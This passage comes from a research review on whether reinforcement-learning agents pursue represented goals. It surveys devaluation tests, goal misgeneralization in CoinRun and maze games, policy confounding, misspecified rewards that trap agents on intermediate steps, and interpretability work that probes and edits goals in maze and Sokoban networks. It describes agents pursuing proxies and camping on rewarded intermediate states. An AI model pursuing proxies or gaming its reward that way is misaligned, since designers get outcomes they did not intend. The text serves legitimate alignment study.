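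In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) use successor representations to explain how brain circuits that learn from simple prediction errors could produce behavior that looks like planning. Experiments with people use a design similar to the swaps on the grid. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants first saw two sequences of three images, each leading to a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting images.

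*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* summarizes experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had more difficulty when the route changed than when the reward changed. This fits a successor representation, but a planner could show the same pattern if it learned about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes, so one surprising observation would correct 90 percent of an error about a reward but only 30 percent of an error about a route. A tester should therefore give an agent enough experience of the changed route before concluding that it can't plan.

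### Attempts to produce habits in people

Overtraining produces habits much less reliably in people than Adams's results in rats suggest. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practiced longer for food rewards became less sensitive to devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues ran five experiments, and overtraining did not produce habits in any of them. Pool and colleagues found no overall effect of longer training in a study across several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues also found none.

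Many participants in these experiments kept responding for outcomes they no longer had reason to want, but did so about as much after short training as after long. Pool, Gera and their colleagues suggested that most participants had formed a habit almost immediately, so further practice could do little to strengthen it. *The evaluation of devaluation* offers nearly the opposite explanation, that participants were still acting toward a goal because the experimenters had not properly devalued the outcome. People who have eaten their fill of a snack may still want a little more, or may think that the experimenter wants them to continue. The researchers repeated the experiment with money instead of food to avoid such problems, and again found no effect of training length.

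Comparing short and long training can't show whether all participants formed a habit early or were pursuing a goal all along, because both explanations predict no difference. A more thorough devaluation should leave their persistence largely intact if they had formed a habit, but remove most of it if they were pursuing a goal.

Contingency degradation hasn't resolved the problem. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, the test showed no sign of habit after three days of training, although responding to the practiced cue had leveled off after only three blocks of trials. Time pressure may reveal more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that a bias toward overtrained responses appeared when people answered quickly and mostly disappeared when they answered slowly. This would make sense if people form habits but usually have time to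 correct them. But the researchers excluded about half the participants in one version of the experiment and about 30 percent in another, so the size of the effect in people generally is uncertain.

One recent experiment did find that longer training produced more habit. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, participants used a phone app in their daily lives, which gave them more natural opportunities to practice than a laboratory session. But the most engaged participants, who got the most training and reward, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning, which produces cached values, with goal-directed behavior instead of habit. If that result holds up, it would be hard to reconcile with Daw and colleagues' theory, in which cached values produce habits.

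Given the human results, a tester should not assume that a heavily trained agent is acting from habit. The tester should also confirm that the devaluation worked before testing the agent's walk, for instance by placing the agent next to the target and checking that it now avoids stepping there.

### Whether habits serve goals

Some psychologists doubt that habits and goals are alternatives. Bernhard Hommel's theory in *GOALIATH* treats action as a compromise among many criteria, which can include biological drives, lasting needs and current instructions. On this view, devaluing a snack removes only one reason to press a button for it. A person who keeps pressing may be satisfying other criteria, such as doing what the experimenter asked or saving effort.

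*Hierarchical Action Control* instead describes goal-directed control and habits as working together. An agent might choose a practiced sequence for its outcome, then carry out the steps without checking that outcome again. The walk along row 4 could be such a sequence. The agent would then have a goal when it set out and act out of habit along the way.

Heyes and Dickinson's 1995 reply to Allen and Bekoff applies to the broad version of this view. They point out that people readily find intentions behind behavior, even in sunflowers that turn toward light, so a theory has to specify when a goal-based explanation would be wrong. If any persistence after devaluation can be evidence of some other goal, devaluation can never reveal a habit. Hommel's criteria avoid this problem only if researchers can identify the other criterion and change it. For instance, if people keep pressing because they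 think the experimenter wants them to, telling them they can stop whenever they like should make them press less.

The hierarchical version is easier to test. If the agent on the small grid chooses the whole walk as a unit, devaluing the target before the agent leaves should stop it setting out. Devaluing the target once the agent is in column 5 should make little difference until the sequence ends. An agent with a simple habit should make the walk in both cases, while one that checks the target's value at every step should change course in both. The results from Balleine's rats don't fit the idea of a single unit very well, since devaluation reduced the second action of their sequence and left the first unchanged.

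### Devaluing the target of an override

These tests apply to the agent that skips the northern square and walks straight to the target. The tester devalues the target, confirms that the agent has registered the change, and gives it the same subgoal from the same start. If the agent still walks straight to the target, a habit or cached values probably produced the override, though this test can't easily distinguish between the two.

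If the agent stops going to the target, it probably used information about that outcome, which is evidence of a represented goal. It need not have planned the walk, since a successor representation would be enough. If it now visits the northern square, it had probably been skipping the subgoal partly because of the target's value. If it ignores the square and wanders off, it may never have learned to use the subgoal signal.

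Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show that the agent represents its reward signal. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less because a food had become unpleasant, and they didn't need a concept of the brain signals that had strengthened their pressing. An agent could likewise stop walking to the target because the target now looks bad, without containing any information about the score. The tester would have to separate the reward from the outcome to look for that information.

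## Agents tested after their goal was separated from its usual cues

A tester has to know which outcome an agent pursues before separating that outcome from the reward, and experiments with video-game agents show that the outcome is easy to misidentify. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in games where the rewarded object always appeared with some other cue, such as a fixed position, and then separated the two. The agents kept their skills but usually followed the cue instead of the object.

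Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned reward in training. An agent that gets stuck or wanders shows a failure of capability instead.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward, and touching it ends the run. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The rest of the layout varied across 100,000 generated levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

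The reward function correctly rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. But on the training levels, going right gave the same return as going to the coin, much as in Turner's example of the red square.

The coin did have some influence on the agents. An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes because it is in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often this would happen. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, even when every training level had the coin at the end.

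It is less clear whether "going right" counts as a goal. The paper's formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents, which pursue targets, and devices, which react by fixed rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The researchers checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. A path that reliably led to the target's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random after the starting point changed had a probability of about 7 percent.

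However, a script generated those paths, so the check shows that the definition can sort clear cases but doesn't show that the CoinRun agents belong in either category. Their classification would also depend on the list of devices, as it did on the small grid. "Move right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a fairly short rule, and an observer who included it in the list might well classify the CoinRun agent as a device. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is hard to apply in complex environments.

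### A corner, a color and a pile of keys

The second game is a maze with a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The corner was now an imperfect guide to the cheese's location, but the agents still relied on it unless the region was quite large.

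In another version of the maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time, so it could not rely on position. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so either choice could be wrong only by reference to what the designer intended.

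The keys-and-chests task is closest to the subgoal experiments. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only the chests give reward, whereas in Lee's key-door task the key gave points of its own.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and gathering keys was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents usually went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys had no use. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

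This behavior reduced the discounted return only slightly. The discount factor was 0.999, so if gathering useless keys delays the last chest by 100 steps, that chest still contributes about 90 percent of its undelayed value. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to value keys because they come across keys more often than they open chests, which makes "get keys" easier to learn. An agent can therefore come to value a step toward the reward for its own sake, even when that step is not itself rewarded.

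### How often training must separate goal and cue

In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random location in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This suggests that the agents could learn to look for the coin, but the original training did little to encourage this.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that separating the goal from the cue in 2 percent of training levels is not always enough. They built three grid games modeled on the earlier ones and varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese usually lay in a corner, ordinary training kept producing corner-seeking agents until the share reached about 10 percent. The figure was similar for the game with keys and chests. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 percent was enough.

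A simple bound explains why rare exceptions to the cue may not change what an agent learns. If returns range from 0 to 1 and α is the share of levels in which following the cue gives a worse result, a policy that always follows the cue averages at most α below the best possible return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of that best average, it can stop at the cue follower whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if α is 1 percent, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The bound shows only that this outcome is possible, because it assumes nothing about which policies a network learns most easily.

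The same reasoning applies to a subgoal signal. If only 1 training run in 100 contains a subgoal off the direct route, and returns lie on the same scale, an agent that ignores the signal loses at most 0.01 on average. Lee's agents may also have had little to lose by ignoring the signal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training more often on levels with high regret, which is the best return available on a level minus the return the current policy earns there. Regret is almost zero for a corner-seeking agent when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere, so the program selects the rare levels where the cheese is not in the corner. When the cheese was in the corner in 99 percent of levels, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese, while ordinary training did not.

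The method depends on accurate estimates of regret. When the program computed the best return exactly, the most flexible version worked at every nonzero share tested. In practice, though, a program often has to estimate that return from the best run so far. In the keys-and-chests game, agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training.

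The researchers also tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Better methods and more varied training increased the share of positions in which an agent succeeded, rather than switching its goal all at once. The same agent can reach the cheese in one position and miss it in another, which is a good reason not to assign it a single goal based on one test.

### Two parts of one agent with different preferences

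All of Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents used an actor-critic method. In CoinRun, they examined the actor and the critic separately. They measured the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable, so the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed these estimates would have stopped there or come back, but the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimate was high near the wall, and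 the actor moved right.

The actor-critic update could explain this. In training, the place the critic rated highly was always to the right and the run ended at the coin, so the actor could learn which direction to go without learning where to stop.

The critic had not trained on places beyond the wall either, so its lower estimates there could reflect unfamiliar images more than a preference for the wall. Even if they do, the estimates don't explain what the actor did.

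This makes "the agent's objective" ambiguous. In CoinRun, someone who examined the critic might say the objective was to reach the wall, while someone who watched the agent would say it was to go right. Only the actor selects moves after training, so an override is evidence about the actor, not the critic. This particular split can't occur in a Q-learning agent, because its value estimates determine its moves.

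The result also means that accurately measuring a value estimate inside a network would not necessarily reveal what guides the agent's actions, even though the same network produces both the estimate and the actions.

### How a policy can make its own signal unnecessary

Langosco and colleagues deliberately arranged for the coin and the wall to appear together. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create a similar correlation through its own behavior, an effect they call policy confounding.

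The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal, shown only at the start, indicates which of two goals is correct. The agent has a memory, so it can retain this information as it walks along a corridor to the goals at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each step.

A well-trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the upper or lower path to the matching goal. After the first step, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because if it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green.

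The paper defines this precisely in terms of the information the agent needs to keep. A representation is sufficient, or Markov, if it predicts rewards and later situations as well as the full history does, for every possible situation and action. A sufficient representation is minimal if removing any information would make it insufficient. In this maze, the minimal representation contains the original signal and the current location.

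A representation minimal under a policy needs to predict well only in the situations the policy visits and for the actions it takes there. For the well-trained agent, the location alone is enough after the first step. For a policy that never leaves the start, even an empty representation would be enough, because nothing ever changes.

The shorter representation works only while the agent follows its trained policy, under which reaching the green goal always brings 1 point. If an experimenter puts the agent there instead, it may gain or lose a point, depending on the signal. The policy produced the correlation between place and reward, so the correlation disappears when something else determines where the agent is.

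Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that pushed the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. Agents trained with PPO could no longer reliably choose the correct goal. After a green signal and a slip, such an agent could follow the lower path to the purple goal because it was relying on its location, which no longer matched the signal. It would have lost 2 points compared with the correct choice, though an observer might think it had rejected the instruction in favor of a goal it preferred.

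The learning curves, averaged over ten training runs, are the most informative part of the experiment. Performance at first improved in both the ordinary maze and the icy one. It then fell in the icy maze as the agents settled on their preferred routes, though they still did well in the ordinary maze. The agents had apparently learned to use the signal and then stopped using it. This resembles Dickinson's account of overtrained rats, in which rats that behave steadily no longer get the experience they need to keep associating an action with its outcome.

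Testing only the finished agent would not show whether it dropped the subgoal signal late in training or never learned to use it. A tester could tell these cases apart by saving copies of the agent during training and testing those too.

The other two environments show that the problem isn't limited to colored signals. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key near the start of a corridor and carries it to a door at the end, with no reminder of whether it has the key. It can rely on its position instead of memory, because it always has the key by the time it gets near the door. The agent had trouble when the researchers started it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent can always observe its row, but its usual route never leaves the top row, so its policy can stop using that information. The agent then makes errors when a barrier forces it onto the bottom row.

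Suau and colleagues tried several ways to keep the training varied:

- **Learning from older experience.** A DQN agent, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay memory, performed optimally in both versions of all three environments. Its memory contained moves from many earlier policies. In the Frozen T-Maze, a memory of 100,000 moves was enough to prevent the problem, but one of 10,000 was not.
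- **Continued exploration.** The agent with the smaller memory also did well on the ice if it kept choosing random actions 10 percent of the time.
- **Random disturbances.** Replacing 20 percent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones kept its performance from falling in the Frozen T-Maze. It wasn't enough in Key2Door.

These results come from very simple environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. But the results show that a finished policy may not use a signal in its input, even if the agent learned to use it earlier in training.

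### When the reward pays for the means

In CoinRun and in keys and chests, the reward was correct but the agent learned something else. A designer can also reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and notes that it can occur alongside goal misgeneralization. Misspecification matters for overrides because a reward function may give reward for intermediate steps, so that pursuing reward and pursuing the final goal lead to different behavior.

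*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state with no reward, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 point, and a goal state worth M points. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the intermediate state with a small probability ε. Its next move takes it to the goal, and then it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

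Someone who wants the agent to reach the goal as often as possible cares about its average reward per step. If the agent always moves on, this average is

r* = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

When ε is 0.02 and M is 20, a full cycle takes 52 steps on average, with 50 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The agent earns 19 points per cycle, or about 0.37 points per step.

Suppose the training reward adds 1 point for each step at the intermediate stage instead of subtracting 1. Completing the cycle then earns 21 points in 52 steps, about 0.40 per step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 1 point per step. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay there and never reach the goal again. By the original scoring, it averages −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a reward of just 0.4 points per step at the intermediate stage would be enough to cause this,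 although the goal is worth 50 times as much.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this three-state example. They consider a training reward that mixes the true reward with value, the reward the agent can expect from a state onward. The intermediate step has a high value because the goal comes next. If the amount of mixing stays above some fixed positive level, however small, the agent will get stuck when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

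This kind of mixing can arise when a program learns the reward from human choices. Suppose a person prefers a video clip in which a game character has almost reached a key, because the character is about to succeed. A common learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within each clip, so it assigns a reward to the character's position near the key. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps in this way, the method can learn the value of each state instead of its reward.

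Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward function gave the agent reward for being near success, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung.

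Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. If the top rung has a positive potential Φ, an agent standing still there receives γΦ − Φ on each step, which is zero or slightly negative, so it gains nothing by waiting.

The agent on the ladder was collecting the reward it trained on, while the one that gathers useless keys was giving some up, even though both seem to have mistaken a means for an end. An agent could therefore represent its training reward perfectly and still stay on the ladder. To interpret either agent, a tester has to consider both what the reward function rewarded and what the designer wanted.

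### Goals left over from earlier training

Recent work has moved from showing that agents can follow the wrong cue to predicting which cue they will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. Twelve learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

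The agent's choices between objects were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the comparisons and used the scores to predict the rest. In about 90 percent of the remaining comparisons, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although training had never required the agent to choose between two goals.

Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. But the two experiments used different objects, and Brown and Young found large differences even between individual features. The × shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Neither result therefore establishes a general rule about whether shape or color has more influence on networks.

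Agents also kept preferences for features of their first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a weight and adding the weights to get an object's value. In a simplified version, with all features equally easy to learn, training changes the weights w by

w ← w + [(c − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where φ contains a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature, and c is the value at which training stops.

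Suppose c is 4 and all weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. A red ring then starts with a value of 2 because it is red. Training on the ring adds 1 each to "red" and "ring", so the weights are now 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. The red ring now has a value of 4, but the red cross has a value of 5. The model predicts that in a maze with both objects, the agent will choose the cross, its old goal, about 73 percent of the time.

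The full model, which allows features to differ and to affect each other, predicted the choices of two-stage agents even when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent came from a single training run, and all of them used the same type of network.

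These findings make an override weaker evidence that an agent represents its training reward, because the agent may be pursuing something that earned reward at an earlier stage. But they don't show that the agent represents an outcome. A network that simply moves toward objects with certain features, and more strongly toward some than others, would also make consistent choices.

The distinction between goals and capabilities is also less clear in some newer agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planners that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It notes that judging a target depends on the agent's capabilities, so a planner that overestimates what it can do may choose the wrong goal.

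Langosco, Suau, Abdel Sadek, Brown and their colleagues separated objects from their cues by changing where things were, what they looked like or how the agent reached them. They did not run a revaluation test, which would make a familiar goal worthless and then check whether the agent's behavior changed immediately.

Brown and Young's maze would suit such a test. A tester could devalue the red cross after training, then check whether the agent still goes through the maze to reach it and whether it now avoids other red objects too.

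### Which of these an override would reveal

An agent can perform well by relying on a correlate of the goal, such as the color yellow, on position or direction, or on an intermediate step, such as collecting keys. An override test is poorly suited to detecting reliance on a correlate like color. If the target on the small grid is red and the agent is heading for red, changing the subgoal signal changes neither the target's color nor the agent's path. To detect this, the tester would have to paint the target blue and another square red.

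An agent is more likely to reveal that it relies on its position when it follows the subgoal. An agent that overrides the subgoal stays on its practiced route, where its position is as good a guide as it was in training. If the agent instead follows the subgoal to the northern square and then keeps going east without returning to the target's row, its failure to reach the target suggests that it relied on being in row 4. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze similarly moved agents to places where their usual cue was wrong.

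An override test can reveal reliance on an intermediate step if the assigned subgoal conflicts with that step. For example, a tester could direct a keys-and-chests agent to a square away from the remaining keys when it already has enough keys for every chest. If the agent skips the square and collects more keys before opening the last chest, getting the reward sooner doesn't explain why it skipped the subgoal. The tester should also check whether keys earned points in training, because if they did, as in Lee's task, the agent may still be pursuing reward.

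## Looking for goals inside trained networks

In every test so far, researchers change something around the agent and observe where it goes. They can also look inside the network, because its internal activity is a list of numbers that they can record and overwrite at each step. For an agent that skips a subgoal, this could show what information produced the choice. Researchers first look for information about the target, the subgoal or the reward in this activity, then alter that information and check whether the agent's behavior changes as predicted.

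### Reading information and altering it

Suppose h is the list of numbers inside the network at one moment, and a researcher wants to use it to tell which column the target is in. A linear probe has a list of weights wₖ for each column k. For each column, it multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results to get a score, wₖ·h. The probe's answer is the column with the highest score. The researcher fits the weights on recorded runs in which the target's column is known, then tests the probe on new runs. The network's own parameters don't change.

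The simplest way to alter the information is to add one of these lists of weights to the activity:

h ← h + c × wₖ

The value c sets the strength of the edit. If k is column 3, the edit raises the probe's score for column 3, and the later layers compute the agent's move from the altered numbers. An agent that uses this information should head for column 3. Researchers compare the edit with a random one of the same size to rule out the possibility that the agent's behavior changed only because the edit damaged the network.

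*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for networks that control robots. Probing tests whether a network's activity can be used to predict an action's effect, and steering tests whether changing the activity changes that effect.

A successful probe is weak evidence on its own, because the agent may not use the information the probe reads. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models navigate a 5-by-5 grid to reach a goal within 24 moves. The models could see only the four neighboring cells. The researchers trained a probe to read how far the goal would be after each possible move, given the part of the map revealed so far. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe picked the best move in about 98 percent of situations, but the model picked it in only about 41 percent. The model reached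 the goal on fewer than 13 percent of the maps, far less often than the probe's accuracy alone would suggest.

The probe may have estimated distances that the model had never computed, because the model's activity also contained the map revealed so far. Luo and colleagues report that the probe still ranked the moves correctly when a wall made a detour necessary, so it was not relying on straight-line distance. But it could have learned to rank any move toward a known wall lower.

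A failed edit isn't conclusive either, because the direction that best predicts a quantity may not be the one that the rest of the network responds to. When the researchers changed the activity along the probe's direction, the effects on the models' choices were small and inconsistent. They then measured how the activity changed when a cell on the map switched between free and blocked, and built an edit from those changes. This edit shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. A researcher who tries only the probe's direction could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the information.

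### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Turner, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region in the upper right corner. The researchers put it elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looked at the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate.

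The agent reached the cheese in about 71 percent of these mazes. The researchers used three distances to predict, with 82 percent accuracy, whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared route lengths would have little use for this distance, because walls can make the route to nearby cheese long. The finding suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracted the agent.

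About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. They found the channels by inspection rather than with a probe, but like probe evidence, this shows that information about the cheese's location is present.

To find out whether the agent used it, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. Both replacements disturb the network, but only the first gives it the wrong location for the cheese.

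The researchers also set a single number in one channel to a high value and left the other 32,767 alone. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that this number corresponded to and ignored the real cheese. However, the edits gave only partial control. When the researchers edited all 11 channels, the agent moved directly toward the chosen square with an average probability of about 0.70 per step, which makes the chance of a ten-step walk without a wrong turn under 3 percent. Squares far from the route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

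By the standard used here, the network represents the cheese's location, since editing that information changes the agent's path to match. This is better evidence of a represented goal than any override in Lee's experiments. But the goal is a modest one, because the edit has much the same effect as showing the agent cheese in another place, and an agent with only a simple tendency to approach cheese would also change its path. The experiments also don't show whether anything in the network represents the 10 points the cheese earned in training.

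### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned this game without a built-in model of how its actions change the board. The agent's network has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move.

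The researchers guessed that if the agent planned, it would keep track of two things for each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They used a separate probe for each, and its only input was the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square.

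As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. It did far worse, which suggests that the network probes were not solving the puzzle themselves. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the control probe considerably but made little difference to the network probes. The network had apparently already gathered the information at the square where it was needed.

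When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network first marked out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The researchers also forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait, whereas a habit triggered by the current square wouldn't need the extra rounds.

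To test whether the agent used these plans, they built 400 levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally took the short route. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long route began. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five edits.

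| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are good results, especially since the agent had to finish the puzzle afterward. But the random edits to the agent's route also worked more often than one might expect, and their success varied widely. In the third layer, the average and spread imply that at least one of the five random directions worked in over two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long one. The edits to the box's route in the third layer are more convincing because random directions almost never worked there.

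Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved during training. The probes became accurate at about the same stage that extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more levels. This supports the view that the agent uses the plans to solve puzzles, although both changes could have a common cause.

### A plan and the reason for it

These experiments show that the agent represents a plan, but a plan doesn't include the reason for following it. On the small grid, a plan might be an arrow pointing east on each square of the row. Those arrows would be the same whether the network drew them because the target was in column 9, because it predicted 30 points there, or because it learned to draw arrows along that row.

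If a probe could decode the straight route before an overriding agent took its first step, this would be evidence that the agent had planned to skip the subgoal. To find out why, a researcher would have to change something the plan depends on without directly editing the arrows. For example, if the network stores the target's location separately and the researcher changes it from column 9 to column 3, the arrows should change to lead to column 3.

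Bush and colleagues altered the plan itself. They repeated their edit to the short route at every step, so an agent with a reason to prefer that route had no opportunity to go back to it.

### What "value" means in the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights of another network of the same design build its plan. They sorted the network's 96 channels by function and found 59 that store movements. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for instance, a high number at a square means that a box there will go down. When the researchers wiped the memory in these 59 channels, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they wiped the other 37.

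Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the directions found by earlier probes. Edits to the channels that track the agent's own movements made it take a different move chosen by the researchers 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for edits using the corresponding probe. The researchers found that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the relevant ones.

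The network extends its plans using small sets of weights that link each square to its neighbors. If a box is moving right, these weights raise the "right" channel at the next square along, so they encode where a move leads. The researchers call this a transition model, though it is incomplete. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the later, retitled version of the paper, describes it in the abstract as "part of a learned transition model".

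The researchers' claim about a value function concerns the strength of the activity along a route. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles negative activity, and both spread from square to square. If a route runs into a wall, the negative activity travels back along the route and erases it. When they made the activity at the wall positive, the network tried to route a box through the wall. When two routes start from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This stopped when the researchers removed the weights between the two channels.

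This activity resembles the Q-values of Q-learning because it helps determine which action the agent takes in each situation, but it isn't a prediction of points. In training, the agent received 1 point for putting a box on a target, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for each step. A 20-step route to a target therefore earns 1 point less than a 10-step route to the same target, but Taufeeque and colleagues report that the activity along a route doesn't reflect its length. The agent still usually takes the shorter route because plans grow only a few squares per round, so the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

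The network also has a critic, which did learn to predict reward during training. The researchers suspect that it estimates the remaining penalty by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, the network predicts its training reward well, but only after the plan exists, and the agent's moves don't depend on the prediction. As in CoinRun, finding reward in the critic wouldn't show that it guides the agent's moves.

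Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for planning is strong enough to make this conclusion reasonable. But the agent plans, compares routes and abandons bad ones using a quantity that omits part of its training reward. So evidence that an agent planned its override would not be evidence that it represents its training reward.

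The network may also not contain a goal that anyone could edit. Its activity encodes the locations of boxes and targets, but its tendency to connect boxes to targets is built into weights that start a route wherever either appears. A researcher could move a represented target by changing the activity, but would probably have to change the weights to stop the agent from trying to connect boxes to targets.

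### Claims of reward signals in language models

Some recent studies report reward or value signals inside language models. "Value" has a different meaning in each, and the evidence that the models use these signals varies.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use "value" for the chance that the model's answer will be correct. They trained a small network to predict this from a model's activity as it worked through problems, then kept only the most important inputs. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer, which they call "value neurons", were enough to predict success about as well as the whole layer. They also describe "dopamine neurons", whose activity rises when a reasoning step makes a correct answer more likely and falls when a step makes it less likely.

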